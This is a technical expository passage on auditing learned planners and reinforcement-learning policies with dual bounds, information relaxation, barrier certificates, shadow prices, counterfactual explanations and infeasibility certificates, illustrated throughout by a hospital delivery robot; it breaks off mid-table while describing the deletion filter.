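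Their work also shows where discounting had made certification easier. Without a discount, if a state's only action loops back to itself, the equation for its probability of reaching a target is x = x, so x = 1 satisfies it even though the agent never gets there. Chatterjee and colleagues therefore add a second number to each state when they certify a lower bound, a kind of distance that proves the target can be reached.

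### Why a learned critic is not a certificate

Many reinforcement-learning methods train a critic, a network that estimates values, alongside the policy. A certificate also assigns values to states, so one could try using the critic as a certificate.

Suppose the critic assigns 10 to both wards. In A the inequality holds, because staying gives 1 + 9 = 10 and moving gives 9. In B it fails by 1, because working there gives 2 + 9 = 11. So 10 is not a bound, and the robot could earn 18. If the robot always stays in A, its experience won't reveal the error, because A is worth 10 under that policy and every step fits the critic's values exactly. The error is in B, which the robot never visits, and it makes moving there look worse than staying.

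*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) warns that these methods can converge to suboptimal policies "without diagnostic indication", and gives an engine-replacement problem in which the Bellman error is zero but the value error is large. More data of the same kind would not help. Jiang and Xie explain that guarantees for values learned from recorded data depend on whether the data cover the relevant states and actions, and on the class of functions being fitted. Even a class that contains the right function is often not enough.

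An auditor can repair the critic by adding a constant c to every value. This raises the left side of the inequality by c and the right side by only 0.9c. To cover a violation of 1, c must be 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, which raises the values of both wards to 20. The bound for A is now valid, though 2 too high. The repair loosens the bounds more as the horizon lengthens. With γ = 0.99, the same violation would add 100 to every value. The auditor must also know the worst violation over all states and actions, which a sample of states can miss.

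Approximate linear programming enforces the inequality from the start. In *The Linear Programming Approach to Approximate Dynamic Programming*, De Farias and Van Roy (2003) fit a weighted combination of chosen basis functions to the value function by solving an LP. (They minimize cost, so their inequalities are reversed.) If the only basis function for the two wards is a constant, the constraint for B raises the fitted value to 20, the same bound as the repaired critic's. Adding a function that is 1 in B and 0 in A recovers the exact values, 18 and 20. The program has only as many variables as basis functions, but it still has a constraint for every state and action, as the formulation in *Linear Programming for Large-Scale Markov Decision Problems* shows. Dropping most of those constraints makes the program solvable, but the result is no longer guaranteed to be a bound.

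### Bounds from seeing the future

When there are too many states to check, an auditor with a simulator can still bound the optimum by sampling. The method, called information relaxation, comes from Brown, Smith and Sun (2010). It lets a hypothetical agent see random events in advance, which can only help, and then penalizes the agent for that advantage.

Suppose an urgent sample worth 10 is equally likely to be in either of two wards, and the robot has time to visit only one. Any policy that doesn't know the location earns 5 on average. An agent that knows the location earns 10, so 10 is a valid but loose upper bound. Subtracting a penalty for this knowledge tightens the bound. The penalty is the estimated value of the outcome minus the expected estimate before the outcome was known. With correct estimates of 10 for finding the sample and 0 for missing it, the penalty for finding it is 10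 − 5 = 5. This lowers the bound to 5, which is exact.

The bound is valid even if the estimates are wrong, because the charges still average out to zero for any policy that cannot see the future. If the estimates are 6 and 0, the charge for a find is 3 and the bound is 7. If they are 30 and 0, the informed agent does best by visiting the empty ward and collecting a credit of 15, so the bound is 15, which is still valid but worse than with no charge. *Information Relaxations and Dynamic Zero-Sum Games* (2014) restates the general result, which covers any amount of extra information and any charge that averages out to zero for such policies.

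A critic that fails as a certificate can therefore still be useful for building a charge. *Lookahead-Bounded Q-Learning* (2020) uses learned value estimates this way during training. To assess a finished policy, *Information Relaxation and A Duality-Driven Algorithm for Stochastic Dynamic Programs* (2020) builds the charge from the policy's value function and compares the resulting bound with the policy's reward. *Weakly Coupled Dynamic Program* (2014) shows that if a value function already satisfies the Bellman inequality, the sampled bound built from it is at least as tight as the function itself.

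The bound can require a lot of computation because the auditor has to find the informed agent's best sequence of actions for each simulated scenario, which can itself be a hard problem. The average over scenarios also has sampling error, so the bound comes with a confidence level.

### Policies under constraints

Suppose the hospital allows at most 4.5 discounted steps in ward B. Moving at once uses 9. The cap adds a linear constraint on visits, and the best value is now 14, halfway between the values of staying forever and moving at once. The robot achieves it by moving with probability 1/11 at each step. A penalty of 8/9 per discounted step in B proves that 14 is the maximum. With the penalty, every policy is worth 10, and a policy within the cap loses at most 4.5 × 8/9 = 4 to the penalty, so its original value is at most 14.

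The problem looks much harder to solve when written in terms of the policy, because averaging two policies does not average their values. For example, a robot that moves with probability one half at each step earns 17.3, well above 14, the average of the two policies' values. Averaging the policies' visits does average their values. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, used this to prove that the best Lagrange multipliers give an exact bound for discounted problems with bounded rewards, provided at least one policy meets the constraints with slack.

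The proof requires that every average of visits be produced by some policy, and a restricted class may not contain that policy. If the robot must follow a fixed rule without randomness, its only permitted policy is to stay, which is worth 10. The best dual bound over the two fixed rules is still 14, so no choice of dual multiplier brings the gap below 4.

Neural networks restrict the class of policies less severely. Paternain and colleagues show that if networks can match any policy's action probabilities to within ε in every state, the remaining gap grows at most linearly with ε. Even over an endless run, the errors have a bounded effect, because the occupancy measures, scaled to sum to 1, differ by at most ε/(1 − γ). With ε = 0.01, this bound is 0.1 at γ = 0.9 and 1 at γ = 0.99, and the largest possible difference is 2. A follow-up, *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual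 Methods* (2019), notes that a neural network can make the loss arbitrarily small. This result concerns only the policies a network can represent, which training may not find.

A more immediate problem for an auditor is that the bound at given prices is the value of the best policy for the charged rewards, and Paternain and colleagues acknowledge that finding that policy is intractable in general. If training finds a policy that is good but not the best, its value may fall below the true bound and so certify nothing. The auditor needs either a function that satisfies the Bellman inequality for the charged rewards or an information-relaxation bound.

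Yu, Baek and Lee (2026) extend exact duality to long-run average rewards without discounting in *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs*. Suppose the robot can stay or move in either of two wards. No fixed rule can make it spend half its time staying in each ward without ever moving, but a rule that moves it rarely enough can come arbitrarily close. The set of achievable visit frequencies therefore has points missing from its edge and may not be convex. Yu and colleagues prove that the prices still give an exact bound, because the missing points don't change the best value. It remains open whether the bound is exact when some states can trap the agent in separate regions.

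An agent that sees only part of the state may need its whole history to act well. Zaccaria, Jordan and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, replace the history with the last few observations and actions. A policy that meets a cost limit in this simplified model may break it in the real one. If old information fades by a factor of 1 − κ per step, the policy's costs in the two models differ by at most 2(1 − κ)^l/(1 − γ)² for a window of length l. Tightening the limit by this margin in the simplified model ensures that the policy meets the original limit in the real one. With κ = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, the window must be at least 11 steps long to bring the margin below 0.1.

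### From a value gap to the policy itself

A policy can earn nearly as much as the best one and still act quite differently. Huh (2026), in *From Value Bounds to Policy-Distance and Active-Face Certificates*, uses the gap to find a region that must contain the best policy and to prove that a particular constraint binds there. The paper applies this to investment, where a neural network decides at each date how to divide wealth among assets, subject to limits such as no negative holdings and no borrowing. If the network holds none of an asset, an auditor would want to know whether the best policy also excludes that asset or whether the network's output was clipped at zero.

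The size of the region depends on how sharply value falls away from the best policy. If acting at a distance d from the best policy loses at least ½cd² in value, then a proven gap of G puts the best policy within √(2G/c) of the deployed one. With c = 2, a gap of 0.01 gives a radius of 0.1, and a gap of 0.0001 gives 0.01. Making the radius ten times smaller requires a gap a hundred times smaller, and Huh proves that the value gap alone can't support a better rate. If c is close to zero, many policies have almost the same value and the region becomes too large to be useful. The distance is an average over the situations the deployed policy visits, so it gives little assurance about rare ones.

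Gaps this small are hard to measure by simulation, because the noise in two simulated averages can exceed the difference between them. Huh rewrites the gap as the sum of a mismatch term at the final date and a complementary-slackness term for each date and constraint, none of which is negative on any simulated path. In a five-asset benchmark with a known solution, the gap was 6.5 millionths. Estimating the two values separately gave a standard error of 85 millionths, while the new form gave 0.006 millionths.

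The test for a binding constraint also works on the robot's original day. Treating the problem as an LP proves an upper bound of 22 on the value of any plan with 12 battery units. With 13 units, the robot can make three deliveries and two collections, worth 23. In a linear or concave problem, loosening a limit that doesn't bind can't improve the best plan, so the battery limit must bind. The poor bound of 32 wouldn't show this, because it is above 23. Huh applies the test to one limit at a time in a given situation, allows for sampling error, and treats a failed test as unresolved.

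Huh fixed the audit procedures before the main runs, but had already used three of the ten one-asset policies during development. Huh used reference solutions only after the certificates were final.

| Problem and source of prices | Policies | Regions containing the best policy | Radius ÷ true distance (mean) | Binding limits proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 asset, learned | 10 | 10 | 3.76 | 64 of 290 |
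| 2 assets, learned | 5 | 5 | 3.95 | 111 of 374 |
| 5, 20 and 50 assets, exact | 15 | 15 | about 1.01 | not tested |
| 20 assets, learned | 1 | 1 | 28.5 | not tested |
| 50 assets, learned | 1 | 1 | 44.8 | not tested |

The procedure never declared a limit binding when it wasn't. At a tolerance of 0.075, it also sensibly rejected the worst one-asset policy, which was 0.060 from the best, because its radius of 0.098 exceeded the tolerance. It accepted the other nine. The low counts in the last column result from this caution. The borrowing limit accounted for about a quarter of the two-asset gap, yet the test proved it binding in only 6 of 114 cases.

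The last three rows show that the difficulty is learning prices when market conditions vary. When conditions are constant, a small convex program supplies the best prices, and the region is almost perfect even with 50 assets. When they vary, a network has to learn prices for every situation. With 50 assets, the policy was only 0.003 from the best, but the learned prices could certify only that it was within 0.151. The low-dimensional tests don't need the method. With one asset, the pipeline took about 19 minutes, including training, while dynamic programming took 0.79 seconds. The method's practical value depends on learning tight prices for problems too large to solve directly, which these experiments have yet to show.

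### Barrier and Lyapunov functions

A hospital may care more that the robot never runs out of charge in a corridor than about the last few per cent of value. Let B be the robot's remaining charge minus the charge it needs to reach the nearest charger. If B is at least zero at the start, is negative whenever the robot is stranded, and never drops below zero under the policy, the robot is never stranded. B is then a barrier certificate. For a system that moves continuously, B never drops below zero if it is rising wherever it equals zero.

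Lyapunov functions certify stability in the same way. Such a function is zero at a target state, positive everywhere else and never increases as the system moves, so a system that starts close to the target stays close. If the function strictly decreases away from the target, the system also settles there. Like the Bellman inequality, both kinds of certificate replace reasoning about whole trajectories with a condition on each state. They don't measure the quality of a policy, since one that keeps a robot on its charger can be safe without completing any task.

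The hard part is finding a suitable function. In *LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026), a language model proposes one as a formula, along with a policy if the system has controls. A program turns the proposal into inequalities and tests them on sampled states. It then sends those that pass to SMT solvers, which search for counterexamples to logical and arithmetic statements, or to Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Counterexamples and failed proofs go back to the model for another attempt.

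In one example, a point moves in a plane, starting within 0.6 of the origin, and must avoid a disc of radius 1 centred on (2, 2). The model proposed the function 1 − x₁² − x₂², which is zero on the circle of radius 1 around the origin. SMT solvers confirmed that this circle encloses every starting point and misses the disc, and that the policy respects its control limits. The system still had to show that the point always moves inwards when it reaches the circle. The inequality for this condition contains a cosine, and the only applicable solver timed out after 30 seconds. After two failed attempts, the system produced a Lean proof that the function rises at a rate of at least 0.3 whenever the point is on the circle.

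The full method produced verified certificates for 81 of 105 test systems. The number fell to 63 with single proposals and no feedback, 57 with SMT solvers but not Lean, and 60 with Lean but not SMT solvers. Five earlier tools could together handle 51 of the systems. They certified 19 under their own conditions, some of which allow numerical tolerances or ignore a neighbourhood of the target, and 11 of those certificates also met the exact conditions. Cao and colleagues certified 40 of the same 51 but missed two that the earlier tools had certified.

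As with predicted prices, a bad proposal fails the check. But the policies in these tests are short formulas that the model chose together with the certificate. An auditor who receives a trained network has to prove the same inequalities with the network in place of the formula.

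## Shadow prices and sensitivity ranges as an account of what a limit costs

The two shadow prices that bound the value of the robot's day also show how much that value would rise if each limit were loosened slightly. The hospital could use them to decide whether to buy a larger battery or lengthen the shift. Rough prices are enough for a valid bound, but for this decision they must be accurate for a change of the size the hospital is considering.

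### A sensitivity report for the robot

If we treat the robot's day as a linear program (LP), a solver's sensitivity report contains these figures:

| Line | Current figure | Price or reduced cost | Range | Audit question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery limit | 12 units | price 1.5 | 8 to 24 | Is a larger battery worth its cost? |
| Hour limit | 8 hours | price 0.5 | 4 to 12 | What does a shorter shift cost? |
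| Value of a delivery | 5 | reduced cost 0 | 2 to 6 | Does the best plan depend on how we valued deliveries? |
| Value of a collection | 4 | reduced cost 0 | 3.33 to 10 | Does it depend on how we valued collections? |

One more battery unit raises the best value from 22 to 23.5, and one fewer lowers it to 20.5. Ranging, the calculation behind the fourth column, finds how far a limit can move before the value of an extra unit changes. If the battery limit is b, a plan that exhausts both limits has x = (b − 8)/2 deliveries and y = (24 − b)/4 collections. Neither number can be negative, so b must lie between 8 and 24. Below 8 units, the robot makes only collections and has hours to spare, so each battery unit is worth 2. Above 24, it makes only deliveries and runs out of hours first, so extra charge is worth nothing.

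The shadow price of the battery limit is constant while the limit stays between 8 and 24, though the best plan changes with the limit. If the value of a delivery changes instead, the best plan stays the same as long as that value is between 2 and 6, but the plan's total value changes. An auditor can use this second kind of range to settle some disputes about the objective. If one nurse thinks a delivery is worth 4 and another thinks it is worth 5.5, the same plan is best under both values. If a third nurse thinks it is worth 7, the best plan under that value is four deliveries.

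The reduced costs are zero because the best plan includes both errands. Suppose a ward proposes a linen run worth 3, which uses 2 battery units and 1 hour. At the current shadow prices, those resources are worth 2 × 1.5 + 0.5 = 3.5, so the run's reduced cost is 0.5. Forcing one linen run into the plan would lower the best value to 21.5. The run is not worth including until its value reaches 3.5.

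Each range holds only if everything else stays the same. A battery of 9 units and a shift of 11 hours are each within their range, and the predicted best value from the prices for both changes together is 22 − 3 × 1.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 19. The true value is 18, because the robot now runs out of charge before it runs out of time. The prediction is still an upper bound, by weak duality.

The standard report also leaves out the coefficients inside the constraints. Suppose the battery ages and each delivery uses slightly more charge. With two deliveries in the plan and a shadow price of 1.5 for charge, the best value falls at a rate of 3 per extra unit used per delivery. But if a delivery used 4 units instead of 3, the best value would fall by only 2, and if it used 2 units, the value would rise by 8. *Sensitivity analysis for linear changes of the constraint matrix* gives a small LP whose best value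 changes much more erratically. Re-solving it at whole-number settings of one parameter misses a sharp peak that steps of 0.01 reveal. The paper therefore computes bounds that hold over the whole interval. On random continuous problems with inequality constraints, its best upper bounds were off by 0.15% and its best lower bounds by 9%. On power-plant scheduling problems with whole-number decisions, the errors were 12% and 47.5%.

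### A limit with more than one price

Suppose the hospital adds a rule that the robot may make at most five trips a day, so x + y ≤ 5. Every plan that the old limits allowed already satisfies this rule, so the best plan is still two deliveries and three collections. But three limits now meet at that plan, although two would be enough to determine it. Such a plan is called degenerate, and its shadow prices may not be unique.

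Let w be the price of the trip limit. The prices must still match the value of each errand, so 3u + v + w = 5 and 2u + 2v + w = 4. These equations give v = u − 1 and w = 6 − 4u. Since no price can be negative, the battery price u can be anything from 1 to 1.5. Every value of u in this range proves the same bound of 22.

In general, the lowest optimal price is the gain per unit from a small increase in the limit, and the highest is the loss per unit from a small decrease. With 13 battery units, the best plan is three deliveries and two collections, worth 23, so the extra unit adds 1. With 11, the best LP plan is worth 20.5, so losing a unit lowers the value by 1.5. A solver usually reports only one set of prices. If it reports a battery price of 1, an auditor could easily conclude that a slightly weaker battery lowers the plan's value by 1 per unit, when the loss is 1.5.

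The sensitivity range shows that the reported price holds in only one direction, because the current limit of 12 is at one end of the range. A solver that reports a price of 1 will give a range of 12 to 15 units, and one that reports 1.5 will give 8 to 12. The auditor can re-solve the problem with one unit more and one unit fewer, or solve two further LPs to find the lowest and highest optimal prices.

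Degeneracy is common in practice. Fellahi gave AFIRO, a small standard test problem with 27 constraints, to three solvers, which found the same optimal value but different prices. For one constraint, HiGHS and Gurobi reported −2.27 and CPLEX reported 0. All three were correct, but an explanation that attributes a plan's cost to a particular limit could change when an analyst switches solvers. For the robot, one valid set of prices has a zero price for the trip limit and another has a zero price for the hours.

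### Whole jobs

Now drop the trip limit and require whole errands. The table shows the best value for several battery sizes.

| Battery units | Best whole-number plan | Its value | LP bound | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 deliveries, 2 collections | 18 | 19 | 1 |
| 11 | 3 deliveries, 1 collection | 19 | 20.5 | 1.5 |
| 12 | 2 deliveries, 3 collections | 22 | 22 | 0 |
| 13 | 3 deliveries, 2 collections | 23 | 23.5 | 0.5 |
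| 14 | 4 deliveries, 1 collection | 24 | 25 | 1 |

Starting from 12 units, losing one lowers the best value by 3 and gaining one raises it by 1, while the LP shadow price is 1.5 in both directions. The last column shows the integrality gap, the difference between the best values of the relaxation and of a whole-number plan.

The shadow price still gives a one-sided bound on the effect of each change. The LP bound rises by 1.5 with an extra unit and falls by 1.5 with one fewer. Since the best plan at 12 units attains the LP bound, an extra unit can raise the best value by at most 1.5, and losing one must lower it by at least 1.5. If the LP bound exceeded the best value by g, these figures would be 1.5 + g and 1.5 − g.

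With 11 units, the learned planner's proposal of three deliveries and one collection is the best possible plan. The LP bound of 20.5 can't prove it. Every whole-number plan has a whole-number value, so the auditor can round the bound down to 20, but that still leaves room for a better plan. To close the gap, the auditor has to split the problem as branch and bound does:

- With at most one delivery, the LP bound is 19.
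- With at least two deliveries and at most two collections, the LP bound is 19.67, which rounds down to 19.
- With at least two deliveries and at least three collections, the robot needs 12 battery units, so no plan exists.

Every whole-number plan belongs to one of these cases, so none is worth more than 19. The certificate is now a list of cases, each with its own proof, and the list can be very long for realistic problems.

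A limit can make the best plan worse even when that plan doesn't exhaust it. In one of Fellahi's examples, a factory assigns five tasks to three production lines at a minimum cost of 43. Lines B and C are full and line A has spare capacity, yet one more unit of capacity on line A would lower the cost by 2 because a different combination of tasks would fit. The relaxation gives line A a shadow price of only 0.5 and the other two lines a shadow price of zero. For whole-number problems, the reliable way to measure a limit's effect is to change it and solve again.

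### Counterfactual explanations

A sensitivity report gives the effect of a given change, but people affected by a plan often want to know what change would get them a particular result. Goerigk, Kurtz and Merten (2026), in *Decision-Tree Surrogates for Weak Counterfactual Explanations in Integer Optimization*, give the example of explaining to a district why it has no health-care facility. The explanation could be that the model would have opened one if the district's population were 10% higher. They question whether sensitivity analysis explains enough on its own.

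An answer of this form is a counterfactual explanation, ideally the smallest permitted change to a problem's data that gives the solution a desired property. Kurtz, Birbil and den Hertog (2026) define three versions in *Counterfactual explanations for linear optimization*. Suppose the day is treated as an LP, and a ward that wants at least three deliveries a day asks how much more a delivery would have to be worth for the plan to include them.

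| Version | What must be true after the change | Value of a delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Relative | Some feasible plan with the property is worth at least a chosen multiple of today's best (here, 1) | 5.33 |
| Weak | At least one best plan has the property | 6 |
| Strong | Every best plan has the property | more than 6 |

At 5.33, three deliveries and one and a half collections are worth 22, as much as today's best plan is worth now, but today's plan would then be worth 22.67, so a solver would still choose it. At 6, the two plans tie, along with every plan between today's and the one with four deliveries, so the ward may or may not get what it asked for. Above 6 it certainly will, but there is no smallest number above 6, so there is no smallest strong explanation.

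When only one figure can change, ranging already gives the weak explanation, since 6 is the upper end of the range for a delivery's value. When many figures can change together, even the relative version is strongly NP-hard in general, so a fast exact method is very unlikely. Kurtz and colleagues found conditions that make it easy, mainly that the data for each option can vary independently of the data for the others. They replace each product of an unknown price and an unknown quantity with a single variable, the total spent on that option, which makes the problem convex for several common measures of the size of a change.

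One test of all three versions used a food-basket problem with World Food Programme data for Syria. A supplier is short of milk and wheat and asks how to change prices so that the cheapest nutritious basket contains neither. The relative explanation was to cut the price of a wheat-soya blend by 22.4%, and took 0.2 seconds to find. The weak explanation was to cut it by 18.3% and raise the price of wheat by 19.3%, and took 2.8 seconds. The strong explanation raised the price of wheat by 19.6% instead, and took 566 seconds. When the supplier could also change some foods' nutritional content, the searches for weak and strong explanations reached the ten-minute limit, while the relative one took about a second. On a standard library of linear programs, relative explanations took about as long to compute as the original solutions.

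A weak explanation for an LP is easy to check. The auditor applies the proposed change, then solves the changed problem with and without the desired property as an extra constraint. If the two optimal values are equal, the explanation is correct. This check matters because Kurtz and colleagues sometimes got explanations that failed it or that changed substantially with the solver's settings.

Whole-number problems are harder both to explain and to check. *Counterfactual Explanations for Integer Optimization Problems* (Engelhardt, Kurtz and colleagues, 2026) proves that deciding whether a weak explanation exists is complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, even if every decision is yes-or-no and only one constraint can change. "Complete" means that the problem is at least as hard as any other at this level. For a problem in NP, a checker given the right evidence can quickly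 verify any "yes" answer. At the second level, the checker may also need a solver for NP problems. Here, the evidence is a proposed change and a plan, and the checker needs the solver to confirm that no better plan exists after the change. *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (2026) notes the common conjecture that this level contains problems outside NP.

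Engelhardt and colleagues could find the smallest changes for knapsack problems with up to 40 items within a few hours. Goerigk and colleagues expect exact methods to fail at practical sizes, so they use a decision tree to approximate the set of valid changes. This approximation is much faster, but the change it finds may not be the smallest.

When only one limit can change, the simple method of trying the nearest values first still works. If the ward asks what battery size would give it at least three deliveries, the LP answer is 14 units. When errands must be whole, the nearest answers are 11 and 13. The best plan has two deliveries at 12 units but three at 11 or 13, so even a smaller battery could give the ward its extra delivery.

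These explanations all describe the best plan under the declared model. If a learned planner makes the decisions, the ward might raise the value of a delivery above 6 and get the same plan, because the planner has learned to repeat its usual schedule or doesn't take the value as an input. The auditor has to run the planner on the changed problem to see whether the plan changes.

### Local surrogate explanations

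Another way to explain a plan is to run the planner on many slightly different problems. In *Coherent Local Explanations for Mathematical Optimization*, Otto, Kurtz and Birbil (2025) sample problems close to the current one, typically 1,000, and run the planning algorithm on each. They then fit simple formulas, called local surrogates, that predict the plan and its value from the problem's data, giving more weight to closer samples. The algorithm can be a heuristic that returns suboptimal plans, so the method could also describe a learned planner.

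Fitting each formula separately can produce a plan that violates the constraint. Otto and colleagues take the problem of maximizing x₁ + x₂ subject to 4x₁ + 4.1x₂ ≤ 10, with neither quantity negative, and treat the coefficient 4.1 as uncertain. Separate linear fits predict that x₁ is 0.11 times the coefficient and x₂ is 0.59 times it. At the current coefficient, this plan uses 11.7 units when only 10 are available, a violation of 17%. This happens because the best plan switches abruptly from only x₂ when the coefficient is below 4 to only x₁ when it is above 4, and the fits blend the two.

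Otto and colleagues therefore penalize a formula when its predicted plan breaks the constraints or doesn't have the value the formula predicts. The penalty makes the formulas more coherent but doesn't guarantee that their predicted plans are feasible. It also requires a declared model, even though the planner can be a black box.

A surrogate's slope resembles a shadow price, and for an LP the two agree if the samples stay within the range where the price is constant. Otherwise the slope is an average. When only whole errands are allowed, a straight line through the best values at 11, 12 and 13 battery units has a slope of 2, and one through the values from 10 to 14 has a slope of 1.6. The LP price is 1.5, but adding one unit actually gains 1 and removing one loses 3. An average slope may be useful to a hospital that will buy many robots with different batteries, but it is the wrong number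 for deciding whether to add one unit to one robot.

### Prices learned during training

Some learned planners contain prices of their own. In constrained reinforcement learning, the designer sets a budget for each resource and the algorithm trains a policy on its reward minus a charge for what it uses. It also adjusts the price λ of each resource after each round:

new λ = max(0, old λ + step size × (average use − budget))

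The multiplier rises when the policy exceeds its budget and falls when the policy uses less than its budget. Its final value is not necessarily a shadow price. If it were, it would give an auditor a sensitivity report with no extra work.

For the robot with two wards and a budget of 4.5 discounted steps in ward B, 8/9 per step is a true shadow price because raising the budget by one step raises the best value by 8/9.

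Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *CLAUSE*, interpret shadow prices the same way for a system that answers questions from a knowledge graph, a network of facts such as which actors starred in which films. One agent adds facts to a working set or removes them, another follows chains of facts, and a third chooses the text a language model reads before answering. The system learns separate prices for edits to the working set, interaction steps (a stand-in for latency) and tokens, the pieces of text the language model reads. Zhao and colleagues state that, at the optimum, the latency price equals the gain in accuracy from allowing one more step on average.

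The learned prices help to control the system. On questions about films, the system was right 87.3% of the time with learned prices and 84.6% with fixed prices. It also used 6% more time and 15% more of the graph with fixed prices. But an auditor has to accept three further premises to read a learned price as a shadow price.

A learned price can be read as a shadow price only if training has converged. The update leaves a positive price unchanged only when average use equals the budget. In Zhao and colleagues' constraint test, the latency budget was 0.7 and the average latency cost was 0.738, so if the figures were similar during training, the next update would have raised the price. The system met its constraints at a rate of 0.340, compared with 0.117 for a version without prices. Zhao and colleagues report a value of 0.004 for the learned prices and treat it as a sign of strong constraint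 learning, since a rival method reached only 0.001.

However, a shadow price that is still rising mostly reflects how long training has run. Suppose it starts at zero and the policy exceeds the latency limit by 0.04 in every round. With a step size of 0.01, the shadow price is 0.004 after ten rounds and 0.04 after a hundred, regardless of how much an extra unit of allowed latency would improve the objective.

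The duality gap must also be close to zero. Suppose a policy stays within its budget and the learned prices give an upper bound that exceeds the policy's value by G. By the same argument as for whole errands, loosening the budget by d raises the best achievable value by at most λd + G, and tightening it by d lowers that value by at least λd − G. The price is informative only if G is small compared with λd. At a price of 0.004, loosening the latency budget by 0.1 would add at most 0.04 percentage points of accuracy plus the gap, so the gap would have to be much smaller than 0.04 points for an auditor to learn anything from the price.

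Prices can converge while a large gap remains, as happens when the robot must follow a fixed rule without randomness. The price is still 8/9, but raising the budget from 4.5 to 5.5 doesn't increase the value. The value stays at 10 until the budget reaches 9, which is enough for the robot to move at once, and then it jumps to 18.

Zhao and colleagues' convergence proof doesn't remove this difficulty, because they assume in their argument for the prices that training has found the best available policy. For given prices, they prove only that training approaches a policy that no small adjustment can improve, under assumptions such as smooth objectives and prices that change much more slowly than the policy. Training a neural network can produce a policy that is only locally best, and the prices then need not match the slope of the best achievable value.

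Finally, the estimates of resource use must be correct. If the robot's software counts only 90% of its steps in ward B, training will settle at 5 real steps, which exceeds the budget of 4.5. The training log would record 4.5 steps and a price of 0.99 per counted step, and both would look normal. In CLAUSE, each interaction step counts the same however long it takes, so even a perfect price would measure accuracy per step and could mislead an operator who cares about seconds. The training budgets also apply to averages, so the price does not measure the accuracy lost under a strict limit on every question.

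Zhao and colleagues let operators impose such strict limits when the system is in use, or set the prices directly. A price that an operator sets is an instruction about how much accuracy to trade for speed, so it can't also measure what a limit costs.

### What a limit costs the deployed planner

Even a perfect shadow price describes the best policy, which can change its whole plan when a limit changes. A deployed planner may respond differently or not at all. The table compares the best plan with the two mechanisms that could have produced the robot's proposal. It shows how the day's value changes from its level at 12 units, assuming that a planner that keeps a reserve makes the best whole-number plan with the rest of its charge.

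| Change in battery | LP price | Best whole-number plan | Planner that keeps one unit back | Planner that repeats its schedule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One unit more | +1.5 | +1 | +3 | 0 |
| One unit fewer | −1.5 | −3 | −1 | 0 |

To predict what will happen tomorrow if it fits a larger battery, a hospital needs the column for its own planner. It can get those figures without a dual solution by running the planner again with the larger battery. To decide whether the battery limit is worth relaxing at all, it needs the column for the best plan.

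The two can also differ in sign. Loosening a limit never makes the best policy worse, because the old plan is still available, but it can make a deployed policy worse. Zhao and colleagues note that retrieving too many facts brings in distracting ones that lower accuracy, so a system that always fills its token budget may answer less accurately when the budget is larger.

For the planner that holds one unit of charge in reserve, the thirteenth unit is worth 3 only because it lets the planner use the twelfth. The hospital could gain the same 3 without buying another unit by retraining the planner to use its full charge.

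## Smallest conflicting sets as an answer to "why not?"

A shadow price measures how the best plan's value responds to a limit, so it can't help when no plan is possible. Suppose the wards need at least three deliveries and at least three collections a day. Three of each would take 3 × 3 + 3 × 2 = 15 battery units and 3 + 3 × 2 = 9 hours, but the robot has only 12 units and 8 hours.

A solver can explain the failure with an irreducible infeasible subset (IIS), a set of constraints that cannot all hold but could if any one of them were dropped. The robot's problem has two:

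- The battery conflict consists of the battery limit and both demands.
- The hours conflict consists of the hours limit and both demands.

A learned planner would still output a plan, perhaps its usual three deliveries and one collection. Either conflict proves that no planner could have met the request, so the auditor should not count the two missing collections against the learned planner.

### Multipliers that prove a conflict

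One can prove a conflict by writing every constraint with ≤, multiplying each by a nonnegative number and adding the results. The table gives multipliers for both conflicts.

| Constraint | Battery conflict | Hours conflict |
|---|---|---|
| 3x + 2y ≤ 12 (battery) | 1 | 0 |
| x + 2y ≤ 8 (hours) | 0 | 1 |
| −x ≤ −3 (deliveries) | 3 | 1 |
| −y ≤ −3 (collections) | 2 | 2 |
| Sum | 0 ≤ −3 | 0 ≤ −1 |

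Any plan that satisfied all the constraints would also satisfy both sums, but both are false, so no such plan exists. Here, the size of each contradiction equals the shortage, 3 battery units or 1 hour.

Farkas' lemma guarantees that every infeasible system of linear inequalities has such a proof. For a system Ax ≤ b, either some x satisfies every inequality or there are multipliers λ ≥ 0 with λᵀA = 0 and λᵀb < 0, but never both. The multipliers are a certificate of infeasibility because anyone can check them by adding up the rows, each weighted by its multiplier. They work like the dual variables in a dual bound. With a multiplier of 1 on the battery constraint, the demanded errands need 15 units and the robot has only 12. The lemma also supplies proofs about neural networks whose layers are written as constraints.

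A valid proof can use more constraints than necessary. The average of the two columns proves 0 ≤ −2 using all four constraints, although either limit could be left out. Chinneck (2007), in *Feasibility and Infeasibility in Optimization*, states that a set of p linear inequalities is an IIS if and only if some proof gives each a positive multiplier and p − 1 of the rows are linearly independent. Each of the robot's conflicts passes this test, with three positive multipliers and two independent rows. All four constraints together fail because they would need three independent rows, and two variables allow at most two.

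When every proof is scaled to end in 0 ≤ −1, the proofs form a convex region, and by the Gleeson–Ryan theorem each IIS corresponds to a corner of that region. The robot's region is a line segment with the battery conflict at one end and the hours conflict at the other. *Irreducible infeasible subsystems of semidefinite systems* (2018) shows that only one direction of the theorem extends to semidefinite constraints, a broader convex class.

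Whole-number requirements make infeasibility harder to prove. With the 11-unit battery, a value of 20 is out of reach only because errands must be whole. The linear program (LP) can reach it, so no multipliers can prove the demand infeasible, and the proof has to go case by case. The IIS has five members: the battery limit, the hours limit, the demand for a value of 20, the requirement that deliveries be whole, and the same requirement for collections. If half a collection were allowed, two deliveries and two and a half collections would be worth exactly 20. According to the abstract of the Fields Institute talk *Can an infeasible MIP solve itself?*, mixed-integer programs (MIPs) have no useful duality for finding an IIS, so solvers mostly rely on brute force.

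### Deletion and elastic filters

The standard brute-force method is the deletion filter. It drops each constraint in turn and tests whether the remaining ones can all hold at once. If they still conflict, the filter discards the constraint for good. Otherwise, it puts the constraint back.

| Constraint dropped | Constraints remaining | Can they all hold? | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery limit | Hours limit, both demands | No | Discard |
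| Hours limit | Both demands | Yes | Put back |
| Delivery demand | Hours limit, collection demand | Yes | Put back |
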